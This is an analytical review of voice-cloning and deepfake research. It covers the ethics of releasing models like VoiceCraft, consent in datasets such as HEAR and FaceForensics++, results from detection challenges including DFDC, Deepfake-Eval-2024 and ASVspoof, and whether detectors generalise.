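*VoiceCraft* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can replace words in a recording or clone a voice from about three seconds of speech. Listeners who compared its edited recordings with the originals found the edited version at least as natural 56% of the time. The team released the code and the weights.

In its ethics statement, the team concedes that people could use the model for impersonation, fraud and misinformation, and calls for caution in deploying it. The team argues for releasing the model openly so that researchers can find weaknesses sooner and build better countermeasures, and says it is working on detection and watermarking.

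The DeepFaceLab team defended its own release in much the same way. People who build detectors do need samples from new generators, but the team could have provided them without making the weights public, either by publishing several thousand labelled fakes or by giving the weights to detection laboratories that applied. Public weights let defenders, and everyone else, make any fake they like without asking anyone. The statement includes no comparison of the benefit to defenders with the risk of misuse.

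The timing is also awkward because the model was available while the detector and the watermark were still in progress. A watermark added later does not mark the output of copies people have already downloaded.

A stronger defence of the release would have been that good cloning models were already public. Peng and colleagues compared VoiceCraft with several models, including XTTS v2, whose code repository had been starred by 26,000 users by January 2024. Its availability weakens the case for withholding VoiceCraft, but also the claim that defenders needed it, since they could already practise on XTTS v2. VoiceCraft was also considerably better at sounding like a specific person, which matters most to an impostor. Listeners rated its clones' resemblance to the real speaker at 4.34 out of 5, against 3.44 for XTTS v2 and 4.44 for real recordings of the same person.

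Whether releasing VoiceCraft did more good than harm depends on how many more fakes detectors catch because their makers had the model, and how many successful frauds used it. Researchers could estimate the first number by training the same detector with and without VoiceCraft's output and testing both versions on real-world fakes. The second is nearly impossible to know, because a model that runs on users' own computers sends no records to its developers.

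### HEAR: restricting the cloned audio

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HEAR Who Said What*, cloned voices to test whether AI models that listen to a conversation can tell who said what, or merely guess from the words. They took recordings of meetings and other conversations and had a cloning model repeat one remark in another participant's voice, so that the words stayed the same but the correct answer changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, scored 96% on questions about which remarks came from the same person, but 48% when it had to get the altered version right as well.

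The experiment needed clones of real people, and the team acknowledges in its ethics statement that it had not asked them. The team also writes that a licence to use a recording is not consent to clone the voice in it. Nothing in ICASSP's model sentence prompts authors to make this distinction. The code and non-identifying annotations can be public, but the cloned audio is available only for approved, non-commercial research. Applicants must give their name, institution and purpose, and sign an agreement that forbids impersonation, redistribution and commercial cloning. The team can revoke access, and people whose voices are in the data can have their entries removed.

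Restricting access to the clones does little to prevent impersonation of these speakers, because someone could clone their voices from the original recordings with another model. Fraudsters with other victims in mind have no use for the data. The restriction is most useful against false quotation. The dataset contains clips in which a recognisable person appears to say something that somebody else said, and without a label a listener would have no reason to doubt them. This benefit is much narrower than preventing the fraud, harassment and deception listed in the statement.

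Restricted access does not supply the missing consent either. The removal procedure helps only speakers who know they are in the dataset, and the team has sensibly deleted the names that would make this easy to find out. A successful request removes a speaker's entries from later versions, but not from copies researchers already have. Vetting probably deters some misuse, because applicants who have given their name and employer have something to lose.

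Lee and colleagues gave up little by restricting access, since serious researchers can still apply. Peng and colleagues would have given up more, because they also wanted to help people who have lost their voices and people who edit podcasts. But they put helping defenders first among their reasons for release, and an agreement like the one for HEAR would have served defenders nearly as well.

### What a statement could change

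An ethics statement might affect whether researchers publish, how they release their work, or what their colleagues come to regard as normal.

There is no evidence that concern about misuse affects the decision to publish, and counts of published papers could not provide any, because a team that abandons a project over its dangers publishes no paper. Guided-TTS 2, a 2022 paper on a model that cloned a voice from ten seconds of audio, described the method in full despite calling misuse "highly likely", though the team withheld the code.

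In two of Barnett's 16 papers, one of them Guided-TTS 2, the researchers said they would not release their code or model because of possible misuse. These two papers and HEAR are the best evidence that ethical concern can change how researchers release their work. They don't show that writing the statement changed anything, since researchers usually write it last and may only be reporting a decision they had already made. The decision also didn't keep cloning unavailable for long. Two of the Guided-TTS 2 researchers, Heeseung Kim and Sungroh Yoon, also worked on HEAR, where their team was able to use two cloning models that other groups had built.

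Comparing papers from before and after the 2020 NeurIPS rule could separate the effect of the requirement from authors' own concern. Barnett counted one paper in 2019 and five in 2020, but only one of the five appeared at NeurIPS, so the rule can't directly explain most of the increase.

That one paper nevertheless had some influence. It warned that the voices in speech datasets "could be overused than they might expect". In 2023 a different team, describing a program that generates sound from text, made the same point in almost the same ungrammatical words. Researchers evidently read each other's ethics statements, at least when writing their own. The ISCA medallist Isabel Trancoso also showed interest in the subject with her 2024 keynote, "Towards Responsible Speech Processing", listed in dblp's *25th Interspeech 2024*. It is unclear whether any of this has changed what researchers build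 or release, and no study has connected ethics statements with a fall in cloned-voice fraud.

Barnett and colleagues recommend that audio conferences require an extra page on ethics, show authors good examples, and perhaps collect the ethics text a week before the paper is due. As a smaller first step, Interspeech could let authors discuss misuse on the two pages it now reserves for references and disclosures, and add a checklist question about what they are releasing, to whom and why. Researchers now have no count of release decisions, and the answers would also provide one.

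## Face-synthesis labs that turned to building detectors

Justus Thies and Matthias Nießner helped create the reenactment program Face2Face, presented in 2016, and within three years they were using it to make fakes for training detectors. They worked with image forensics researchers, including Davide Cozzolino and Luisa Verdoliva of the University of Naples Federico II. The group released a first dataset in 2018, and *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) presented a much larger one.

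A detector learns from labelled examples, and few existed at the time. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) lists one earlier collection with 49 fake videos and another with 640. Training the original deepfake method for a single pair of people took about a day on one graphics processor. A lab that already had several synthesis programs running was well placed to make fakes in bulk.

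### Building FaceForensics++

Rössler and colleagues downloaded 1,000 YouTube clips totaling 509,914 frames. They checked the clips by hand because the synthesis programs failed on faces that were turned away from the camera or partly covered. They then ran four programs on the clips. Face2Face and the newer NeuralTextures, both from Thies and Nießner's own research, changed facial expressions, though NeuralTextures altered only the area around the mouth. FaceSwap swapped faces using a three-dimensional template, and DeepFakes swapped them using the autoencoder method that had spread through online forums. The four programs produced 4,000 fake videos containing more than 1.8 million images.

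Social networks compress uploaded videos. Compression discards fine detail, including many of the traces a detector could use, so the team tested uncompressed, lightly compressed and heavily compressed versions. Its best detector first found the face with the tracker from Face2Face and cut it out with a margin. XceptionNet, an image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs, then labelled the face real or fake. The team trained the network on 720 of the original clips and their fakes, and tested it on 140 others.

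For comparison, 204 people, mostly computer science students, each judged 60 still images. Each image stayed on screen for two, four or six seconds, and half were fake.

| Share of images judged correctly | Uncompressed | Light compression | Heavy compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, face only | 99.26% | 95.73% | 81.00% |
| XceptionNet, whole image | 82.01% | 74.78% | 70.52% |
| Hand-designed pixel statistics | 97.63% | 70.97% | 55.98% |
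| People | 68.69% | 66.57% | 58.73% |

The older forensic approach, based on hand-designed statistics of neighbouring pixels, nearly matched XceptionNet on uncompressed video but did worse than the students under heavy compression. As the team notes, uncompressed video is rare on the internet, so the 99% is a poor guide to how the detector would perform online.

NeuralTextures, the group's newest method, was the hardest to detect. People did worse than chance on most versions, and every detector was less accurate on it than on the other three methods. Rössler and colleagues attribute this to NeuralTextures training a separate model for each manipulation, which makes its artefacts (the small flaws a synthesis program leaves behind) more varied. DeepFakes also trains a model each time, but it always finishes the picture with the same processing steps, so its flaws are more consistent.

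The team also set up a public benchmark with 1,000 images from 1,000 new videos. The team resized and compressed these videos in ways it did not disclose, kept the answers on its own server, and let each entrant submit only once every two weeks. The accuracy of the XceptionNet detector trained on heavily compressed video fell from 81% to 70% on this test, although the fakes came from the same four programs. The detector caught 96% of the DeepFakes images but wrongly flagged nearly half of the genuine ones, partly because any image in which the tracker failed to follow a face counted as fake.

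### Actors instead of YouTube clips

The people in the YouTube clips had not agreed to this use of their faces. Dolhansky and colleagues point out that the rights to such clips were unclear, and that people had publicly objected to datasets that used faces without consent. In September 2019, Google contributed 3,000 fake videos of 28 paid actors who had agreed to take part, made with five methods. Thies and Nießner's group hosts this set alongside its own data, which researchers must apply to download, according to the *FaceForensics++* project page.

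Paying actors solved the problem of consent but made each additional face expensive. With only 28 faces, a detector can learn to recognise the people instead of the forgery. If one actor appears mostly in fakes, a detector can score well by flagging that actor every time, but that won't help it detect fakes of anyone else.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Facebook, which could afford many more actors, announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge on September 5, 2019, with Microsoft, the non-profit Partnership on AI and researchers from eight universities, including Nießner's and Verdoliva's. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019) describes a trial set released that October, with about 5,000 videos made by two methods. The competition ran from December 11, 2019 to March 31, 2020 and offered $1 million in prizes. According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge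 Results* (2020), 2,114 participants submitted 35,109 models.

Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors, all of whom agreed to have their faces altered. It filmed them indoors and outdoors without professional lighting, because the victim of a deepfake may be a private person rather than a politician at a lectern. The finished dataset uses 960 of the actors. Most of its fakes were made with versions of the autoencoder method, which most makers of public deepfakes also used. Some are deliberately poor, to represent fakes made with little effort. Training the models for individual pairs of faces took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 18 years.

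Competitors trained their detectors on about 119,000 ten-second clips, of which 100,000 were fake. They could measure their progress on a public test of 4,000 clips showing other actors. The final ranking depended on 10,000 hidden clips, half showing actors who hadn't appeared in the earlier clips and half taken from the internet. Competitors submitted their programs for the organisers to run, so nobody else could study the hidden clips.

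The model that scored highest on the public test, with 82.56% accuracy, did not win. Selim Seferbekov, a machine learning engineer, won with a model that scored 65.18% on the hidden clips after ranking fourth on the public test. The other prizewinners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. No entry reached 70% on the hidden clips, and Fortune (2020) concluded that researchers were "still mostly groping in the dark". The 65.18% figure needs some caution because Meta AI (2020) calls it "average precision" on its dataset page, which is a different measure from accuracy.

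Hidden data matters partly because competitors adapt to any test they can take repeatedly. The average team submitted about 17 models and could use each public score to decide which changes to keep, including changes that helped only with those particular 4,000 clips. Teams could not tune their models to hidden clips in this way.

Most of the difficulty, though, seems to have come from the internet videos. Dolhansky and colleagues scored the hidden clips of actors and the internet videos separately, using log loss, a penalty that is largest when a model gives a high probability to the wrong answer. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives every video a 50% chance of being fake gets 0.69. Seferbekov's model got 0.20 on the actors and 0.66 on the internet videos. The third-placed team got 0.70 on the internet videos, slightly worse than giving every video a 50% chance. Both groups of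 clips were hidden, so practice on the leaderboard cannot explain the gap. The detectors worked much better on new faces in fakes made by Facebook than on fakes made by other people.

The detectors still worked to some extent on the internet videos, where the best AUC was 0.734, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When Seferbekov's model was set to catch a tenth of the internet fakes, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake, but nearly half were genuine when it was set to catch nine tenths. A much larger share of flags would be wrong on a real platform, where Dolhansky and colleagues think that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake.

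### NVIDIA's early samples

Facebook's hidden test showed that detectors struggled with other people's fakes, but it came only after those fakes were circulating. NVIDIA tried testing at an earlier stage with StyleGAN3, an image generator it published in 2021. StyleGAN3 is best known for photorealistic faces of people who do not exist, which fraudsters can use as profile pictures. These faces are not deepfakes in the strict sense because they show no real person.

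Luebke's *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation* reports that NVIDIA gave StyleGAN3 images to researchers in Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, before releasing the generator's code. The programme aims to detect manipulated media, trace where it came from and judge whether its purpose is malicious, according to DARPA's *Semantic Forensics* page. NVIDIA also gave the researchers 27,000 unpublished photographs from the collection that had supplied the generator's training pictures. Nobody outside the company had seen these photographs, so no detector could do well on them simply because it had been trained on them.

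The detectors were largely ready for StyleGAN3. GAN-Scanner correctly identified up to 95% of the images without having trained on any from StyleGAN3, and a detector from the Politecnico di Milano reached an AUC of 0.999. Kitware (2021), a software company with DARPA funding, reported an AUC of 0.92 for its own detector. *Detecting GAN-generated Images by Orthogonal Training of Multiple CNNs* (2022) describes how a detector can recognize images from an unfamiliar generator. The detector cuts each picture into patches and passes them to several networks trained to be as different from each other as possible, so that they don't all depend on the quirks of the same older generators.

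It is less clear how much the early samples contributed. A detector that had never trained on StyleGAN3 images would have performed just as well if NVIDIA had released the code without warning. The samples did show the researchers that their detectors worked. Edward Delp of Purdue University, who led one of the teams, said early access had also helped them build better detectors. The samples would have mattered most if the detectors had failed. The teams could then have retrained them, and NVIDIA could have postponed the release, though Luebke does not mention any agreement to do so.

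The arrangement took few resources and needed only images. But the test covered only one generator, and the images came directly from its makers. Fakes on social networks come from many programs, and other people have usually cropped, compressed or edited them.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes of that kind. Most of the team worked at TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service that checked suspicious media for journalists and fact-checkers from April 2024 and for the general public from that September. Users uploaded a file, pasted a link or tagged the service's bot on X. To these submissions the team added posts that X users had marked as possibly manipulated in Community Notes, the site's system for correcting posts. After the team removed duplicates, and images and videos without a realistic face, the dataset contained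 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

Nobody knew in advance which items were fake, so seven people had to determine which were. They looked for the original source, read reports by professional fact-checkers and searched for signs of synthesis, such as lip movements that did not match the words. They left out items they could not classify. When the team leader relabelled a tenth of the material, the new labels differed from the original ones for 6.6% of the videos, 7.9% of the audio and 9% of the images. From this the team estimated that a good analyst would be right at least 90% of the time.

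The team then ran nine well-known open-source detectors on the 2024 material, three each for video, audio and images. These detectors had scored almost perfectly on the data in their original papers. The audio detectors, for example, had AUCs of 0.99 or more on data from ASVspoof, the speech community's detection challenge. On the 2024 material, Chandra and colleagues report average falls in AUC of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A detector that starts at 1.0 and loses 50% does no better than chance. The individual scores in the paper imply a fall of about 41% for video, not 50%, but this makes little practical difference, because two of the three video detectors ended at 0.50 and 0.51. One audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than chance.

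The team trained the same detectors further on 60% of the material and tested them on the rest, where they did much better on video and audio than before. The team also tested 22 commercial detectors from companies that had worked with TrueMedia.org, but did not say which product got which score.

| | Best open-source AUC | Best AUC after retraining | Best commercial AUC | Best commercial accuracy |
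|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 82% |

No commercial detector reached the 90% accuracy expected of a human analyst. When the best one for images flagged a picture as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The best retrained detectors were right 75% of the time on video, 86% on audio and 69% on images. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the companies' advantage lies mainly in better training data, which is consistent with the retrained video and audio detectors having come close to the commercial ones.

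The detectors made errors on kinds of material that the older training data lacked. Two of the video detectors were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from newer text-to-video generators, and retraining on similar videos reduced the gap to about 5%. Videos with one altered face among several real ones remained difficult after retraining because designers had assumed that a video was either entirely real or entirely fake. The retrained audio detectors were about 7% less accurate in languages other than English.

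These results may understate the detectors' accuracy in some respects and overstate it in others. People sent TrueMedia.org the items they could not judge themselves, so the collection probably contains more hard cases than an ordinary social media feed. That makes it a fair test of a tool for journalists, but harder than what a tool that screens every upload would usually face. The audio scores overstate the accuracy of the commercial products because, when the source of a recording was unknown, the team labelled it fake only if it contained audible signs of synthesis and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. The retrained detectors also had an easier task, because their training and test material came from the same year.

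### Results since then

Later work has narrowed the gap between commercial and retrained detectors for images. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) trained standard image-recognition networks on the same 60% of the images with better-chosen settings. They reached 81% accuracy, against 82% for the best commercial product. The best retrained detector from Chandra's team had scored 69%, only eight points more than always answering "fake" would have. Much of the apparent commercial lead therefore came from poor tuning.

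*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.915 on the images and 0.822 on the videos, slightly better than the best commercial scores of 2024. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells the detector. BitMind runs a permanent competition that rewards some participants for producing new fakes and others for detecting them, and it builds its product from the winning entries. The version tested dates from April 2026, so it could learn from generators released up to two years after the fakes it was judging. Its success shows that a company can learn to detect old fakes, which is easier than detecting new ones as they appear.

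Although the detector had an AUC of 0.822, Miyachi and Uys report that it caught only 24% of the fakes when they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos.

Small differences between such scores mean little. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) gathers 61 detectors of synthetic text, images and audio into one toolkit because research teams prepare their data, set their thresholds and divide their test material so differently that nobody can fairly compare the published results. Competitions with hidden data avoid much of this problem and are still being held. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes one with 337 participants, who had 24 hours to run their detectors on unlabelled test data. The organisers then checked the leading entries on a private set to catch any that had merely adapted to the first one.

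### Do detectors only learn the lab's artefacts?

A detector trained on a lab's own fakes may learn to recognise that lab's methods rather than fakes in general. For example, if one blending program leaves a faint blur along the jaw of every fake in a dataset, a network trained to separate real from fake will learn to detect the blur, because it is the easiest reliable clue, and may learn little else. It will then score well on other fakes from that lab but miss fakes that were blended differently.

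The evidence for this objection is strong. Entrants in Facebook's detection contest did far better on Facebook's fakes than on other people's, and by 2024 detectors with near-perfect records on academic data did little better than chance outside it. Dolhansky and colleagues wrote in 2020 that models trained on small collections such as FaceForensics++ usually failed on real deepfakes. In a 2023 column, Cozzolino, Nagano, Verdoliva and colleagues, some of whom had helped build that dataset, warned that excellent results under ideal conditions rarely carry over to real use.

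The best defence of shared datasets is that without them, researchers would not have known how well their detectors worked. A team that tests its detector on its own fakes already knows how they were made, and its score can't be compared with anyone else's. FaceForensics++ gave researchers a common test and showed early on how much compression affected detection. Facebook's dataset attracted more than 2,000 teams. Its organisers chose not to propose a detector of their own because they knew too much about the fakes. Chandra and colleagues still want synthetic datasets, because collecting and labelling real deepfakes by hand is too slow to produce enough training data.

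That last argument is now weaker for images. Castaneda and colleagues reached 81% with networks trained first on ordinary pictures and captions, then on about 1,000 labelled images from social media, without any large collection of lab-made fakes. A thousand recent examples from the internet may now help a detector more than a hundred thousand old ones from a studio. Shared lab data did a great deal to make progress in detection measurable, but it has done much less to produce detectors that work on the fakes people actually meet.

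### From detection to less abuse

None of these projects counted abusive videos or frauds before and after a detector came into use, so they provide no evidence that abuse slowed. Chandra and colleagues cite an industry report that the number of deepfakes detected in fraud rose fourfold between 2023 and 2024. That figure is ambiguous, because a better detector finds more fakes even if the true number stays the same.

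Detection can reduce harm only if somebody acts on it in time. A newspaper can decline to publish a fake speech, and a bank can hold a payment. For a woman in a pornographic deepfake, proof that the video is fake may help get it removed but does little else. The datasets also give little coverage to cases like hers. Facebook's dataset shows actors talking, and TrueMedia.org mainly served journalists, who were looking for political deception.

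Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, told Fortune that even an imperfect detector could deter less skilled people from posting malicious deepfakes and leave less work for human moderators. This is plausible, since less skilled people are likely to use old off-the-shelf programs, whose fakes are the easiest to detect. Facebook could have tested it by switching the detector on in some countries several months before others and having people label a random sample of videos from each group. The sample would have to be very large, though, if deepfakes are as rare as one video in a million.

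## ASVspoof: the speech community's detection challenge

Speech researchers ran their first detection challenge in 2015, two years before the Reddit forum for deepfake pornography opened and four years before Facebook's contest. They started early because voices were already used to verify identity. Speaker verification, which some banks use on the telephone, compares a caller's voice with a recording the customer made earlier. An impostor can try to pass this check with synthetic, converted or replayed speech. Researchers call this spoofing, and the name ASVspoof combines "spoof" with the initials of automatic speaker verification.

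Spoofing was a real threat to speaker verification. Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that their own verification system had an equal error rate of 7.6% when it only had to tell speakers from other people talking normally. This rose to 38.5% against synthetic and converted speech. In a separate test with replayed recordings, it reached 45.4%, where guessing would give 50%.

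### Four editions, 2015 to 2021

Zhizheng Wu, Tomi Kinnunen, Nicholas Evans and Junichi Yamagishi organised the first challenge in 2015. *Anti-spoofing Methods for Automatic Speaker Verification System* (2017) describes how they made fake speech with ten synthesis and voice conversion methods. Entrants could train on five of these, and the other five appeared only in the test. This was a sensible design, because a detector won't have samples of an impostor's fakes in advance. The 2015 fakes are now easy to detect. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri, 2025) reports an EER of 0.17% on them for a detector built at Intel.

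The 2017 edition tested the detection of replay attacks, in which somebody records the customer and plays the recording to the system. Replay needs no knowledge of speech synthesis, so withholding a cloning model would not prevent it.

In 2019 the organisers included both kinds of attack. They simulated the replays by computer and used 19 methods, including new neural ones, to make the synthetic and converted speech. Many people helped make the fakes. The paper on the 2019 database has 40 authors, only ten of whom are also named on the paper presenting the challenge. The best entries came close to an EER of zero on the synthetic speech, according to *Probing-Guided Layer Selection from Self-Supervised Speech Models for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Beheshti, Rostami and Chen, 2026).

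The organisers made the 2021 challenge harder by sending synthetic speech over real telephone connections, replaying recordings in nine real rooms, and adding a deepfake test unconnected with speaker verification. For the deepfake test, they imagined someone cloning the voice of a celebrity or an ordinary person from social media posts to blackmail or discredit them. The fakes came from more than 100 methods, and the organisers compressed the recordings as websites do. They supplied no new training data, so entrants had to train their systems on the 2019 recordings.

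The table compares the best entries in ASVspoof 2021 and the next edition, ASVspoof 5, with the best of the detectors that the organisers supplied as a starting point.

| Test | Organisers' best detector (EER) | Best entry (EER) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, synthetic speech by telephone | 9.26% | 1.32% |
| 2021, replay | 38.07% | 24.25% |
| 2021, deepfakes | 22.38% | 15.64% |
| ASVspoof 5, organisers' data only | 29.12% | 8.61% |
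| ASVspoof 5, outside data allowed | 29.12% | 2.59% |

These figures don't form a trend, because every test used different recordings.

The deepfake result surprised the entrants. During a six-week practice phase, they could submit up to three times a day and see their scores on part of the data, and the best EER fell from 11.6% to 0.10%. In the final test, which allowed one submission, the best EER was 15.64%. Yamagishi and colleagues attribute the increase to overfitting, because teams had adapted their detectors to the practice recordings. But the final test also contained attacks and compression methods that were absent from the practice data, so some of the increase may reflect harder material. Facebook's contest had the same two problems a year earlier.

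Lopez and colleagues note that early models also tended to rely on features outside the speech itself, such as the length of silences. The organisers therefore kept hidden versions of the 2021 tests with the non-speech segments removed. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) uses these versions to rule out this shortcut. The Intel detector's EER was 2.1% on the ordinary telephone test and 7.8% on the hidden version. On the deepfake test, it was 1.7% and 5.1% respectively.

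### ASVspoof 5

Earlier editions mostly used genuine speech from about 100 people, recorded in a chamber built to absorb echoes. The fifth edition, held in 2024 and described in *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), took recordings from a large collection of audiobooks that volunteers had read on all sorts of devices. The training, development and test sets contain 1,922 speakers in all, and no speaker appears in more than one set. The recordings are much closer to ordinary sound quality, though reading a book aloud still sounds different from talking on the telephone.

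The organisers also changed how the fakes were made. They divided the audiobook recordings into three parts. One group of volunteers built synthesis systems with the first part, and the organisers used the output to train several stand-in detectors and a stand-in verification system. A second group cloned voices from the second part, tested the clones against these stand-ins and adjusted their synthesis systems to fool the stand-ins more often. The second group then cloned the speakers in the third part, and these clones went into the development and test sets. Some test clones passed through filters designed to mislead a detector or a verification system.

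In earlier editions, the organisers checked only that the fakes fooled speaker verification. Tuning the fakes against detectors is more realistic, since a determined fraudster can practise on any detector that is public or for sale. But the organisers used stand-in detectors rather than the entrants' own, so the test probably understates what an attacker could do with access to the detector a bank uses.

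The volunteers came from 14 institutions, and several had built synthesis systems. Florian Lux of the University of Stuttgart had developed ToucanTTS and Cheng Gong of Tianjin University ZMM-TTS, both of which are among the attacks. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo, a co-author of the survey on AI-generated voices, also contributed. Other fakes came from YourTTS and XTTS, public models for zero-shot cloning. None of the 16 attacks in the test appeared in the training data.

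The organisers' ready-made detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, had done well on earlier editions but now had EERs of 36% and 29%. The lowest EER was 8.61% among teams restricted to the official data and 2.59% among teams that could use outside data. Teams in the second group mostly used models such as wav2vec 2.0, which learn the general structure of speech from large collections of unlabelled recordings. The best entries also combined several detectors.

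Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, found that unit selection, one of the oldest methods of speech synthesis, was among the hardest for their detector to identify. Unit selection joins fragments of real human speech, much as AT&T's Natural Voices did in 2001, so a detector has little to find except the joins. The detector did much better on new systems that shared components with the ones it had trained on.

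Lopez and colleagues found that one of their models, which had not been trained on ASVspoof 5, recognised nearly all the fakes in the test but also flagged many genuine recordings as fake, because compression had altered them. In a later article on the results, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) also report that detectors did worse on speech compressed by neural networks and on fakes with the misleading filters.

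The organisers have made the recordings freely available but not the tools and protocols for generating the fakes, according to *ASVspoof 5* (2026), their article on the database. Sun and colleagues point out that results are harder to reproduce when attacks are partly undisclosed, and that crowdsourced recordings can have unreliable labels.

### Counting the cost of mistakes

Earlier editions had ranked many entries by EER, but a bank has no particular reason to choose the threshold where the two error rates are equal. Letting a fraudster into an account may cost thousands of dollars, while stopping an honest customer may cost a few minutes and some goodwill. For detectors in ASVspoof 5, the organisers therefore replaced the EER as the main measure with a cost:

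cost = 1.9 × share of genuine recordings rejected + share of fakes accepted

The 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is penalized ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine recording. In 1,000 recordings, 950 would be genuine and 50 would be fake. The penalty would be 950 units for rejecting all the genuine ones and 500 for accepting all the fakes, so the first mistake gets 1.9 times the weight. A detector that accepts everything has a detection cost of 1, so any detector with a higher cost is worse than having none.

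Suppose two detectors both have an EER of 5%, which gives each a cost of 0.145 at that threshold. With a more lenient threshold, the first rejects only 1% of genuine recordings and accepts 8% of fakes, so its cost falls to 0.099. At the same rejection rate, the second accepts 20% of fakes, so its cost rises to 0.219. Despite their equal EERs, the first would save a bank about a third of the cost. A bank can also replace the organisers' assumptions with its own losses and estimate of how common fakes are.

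To use such a measure in practice, a bank must choose the threshold before it knows which calls are fake. Rohdin and colleagues show how to do this if the detector's score is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the recording would be if it were genuine with how probable it would be if it were fake. Under the organisers' assumptions, the bank should reject a recording that would be at least 1.9 times as probable if it were fake as if it were genuine. If fakes were rarer, the bank would need stronger evidence to reject a recording.

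Most of the leading entries failed on this point. The winner among entries using outside data had a cost of 0.075 at the best possible threshold, which the organisers found using the correct answers. At the threshold they had calculated in advance, its cost was 1.0, because it accepted every fake. Its scores ranked the recordings very well but weren't likelihood ratios, so that threshold didn't suit them. The organisers had encouraged but not required entrants to submit properly scaled scores. A team can correct the scale if it has labelled recordings like those it will be tested on. One team that had corrected its scale came third with the official data and had a cost of about 0.298 at both thresholds.

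A second contest in ASVspoof 5 tested the whole system a bank would need, which must reject both fake speech and real speech from the wrong person. The organisers' verification system by itself scored 0.687 on a similar measure, where lower is better. Adding their AASIST detector improved this only to 0.681. The best entry that used outside data scored 0.076.

### Detectors on real recordings

In 2022 Nicolas Müller and colleagues tested detectors on a collection called In-the-Wild. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (Shahriar, 2026) reports that it contains 31,779 clips, taken from social media and video sites, of 58 politicians and other public figures, and that 11,816 of the clips are fake. Beheshti and colleagues report that detectors that had been nearly perfect on ASVspoof data had error rates above 30% on these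 clips. The error rate of one detector, AASIST, rose from 0.83% on the 2019 data to 34.8%. Müller later supplied fakes for ASVspoof 5, so the organisers evidently took critics of the older data seriously.

Newer detectors do far better on the same clips. Lopez and colleagues achieved an EER as low as 2.12% after training on the 2019 data and speech from 28 vocoders, the programs that perform the last step of many synthesis systems. They also added noise and distortion to the training recordings. Beheshti and colleagues reached 4.94% with only the 2019 training data, by using selected layers of a large speech model. These results are the best evidence that laboratory detectors can work outside the laboratory.

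Both results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy. Lopez and colleagues chose which version to develop further partly by its score on In-the-Wild, and Beheshti and colleagues included In-the-Wild among the six test sets they used to rank the layers. The Intel team's best all-round model had an EER of 3.19% on the clips but classified only 90.3% of them correctly at a fixed threshold. Shahriar's 4.81% is not evidence of transfer, because that detector was trained on other speakers from the same collection. Even so, a fall from about 35% to between 2% and 5% is too large to dismiss as favourable selection.

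In-the-Wild is also several years old. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available types of detector on speech from three newer synthesis systems. EERs ranged from 7% to 36%, and no detector was best on all three systems. One had an EER of 7% on speech from Dia2 and 27% on speech from MeloTTS. Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI, whose product did best in the comparison, so the company had an interest in showing that free detectors fail. The results still fit those from recordings that TrueMedia.org collected in 2024, on which older audio detectors did little better than chance.

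### Can training data cover the open world?

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that more training data won't solve the problem. A recording depends on the microphone, room, compression, language, speaking style and synthesis system, among other things. Ten microphones, ten rooms, ten compression methods and ten synthesis systems make 10,000 combinations, and one more synthesis system adds 1,000. Berisha and colleagues call the growing gap between these combinations and the available data "coverage debt". Attackers can look for the combinations where a detector is weakest, so its average accuracy is a poor measure of its security.

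To support the argument, they reanalysed tests of a strong detector on nine collections of genuine speech and more than 160 sets of fakes. It made few errors on fakes released in 2019 and 2021 but far more on those from 2024. It also did worse on speech from meetings, interviews and social media clips than on speech read aloud. ASVspoof results may therefore not apply to telephone calls, since even the fifth edition uses audiobooks.

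A detector may not need examples of every combination counted in the multiplication. People can recognise a friend's voice on a bad line without having heard it on every telephone. A detector could do something similar if fakes from different systems share traces that survive changes of microphone and compression. Berisha and colleagues think such traces are inconsistent and will shrink as synthesis improves. The progress on In-the-Wild suggests that there are more of them than this argument implies, at least for fakes from around 2022. Developers can also cover many combinations easily by adding noise, echo and compression to existing recordings. The argument is much stronger for synthesis systems that nobody has built yet, because developers can't add the traces those systems will leave.

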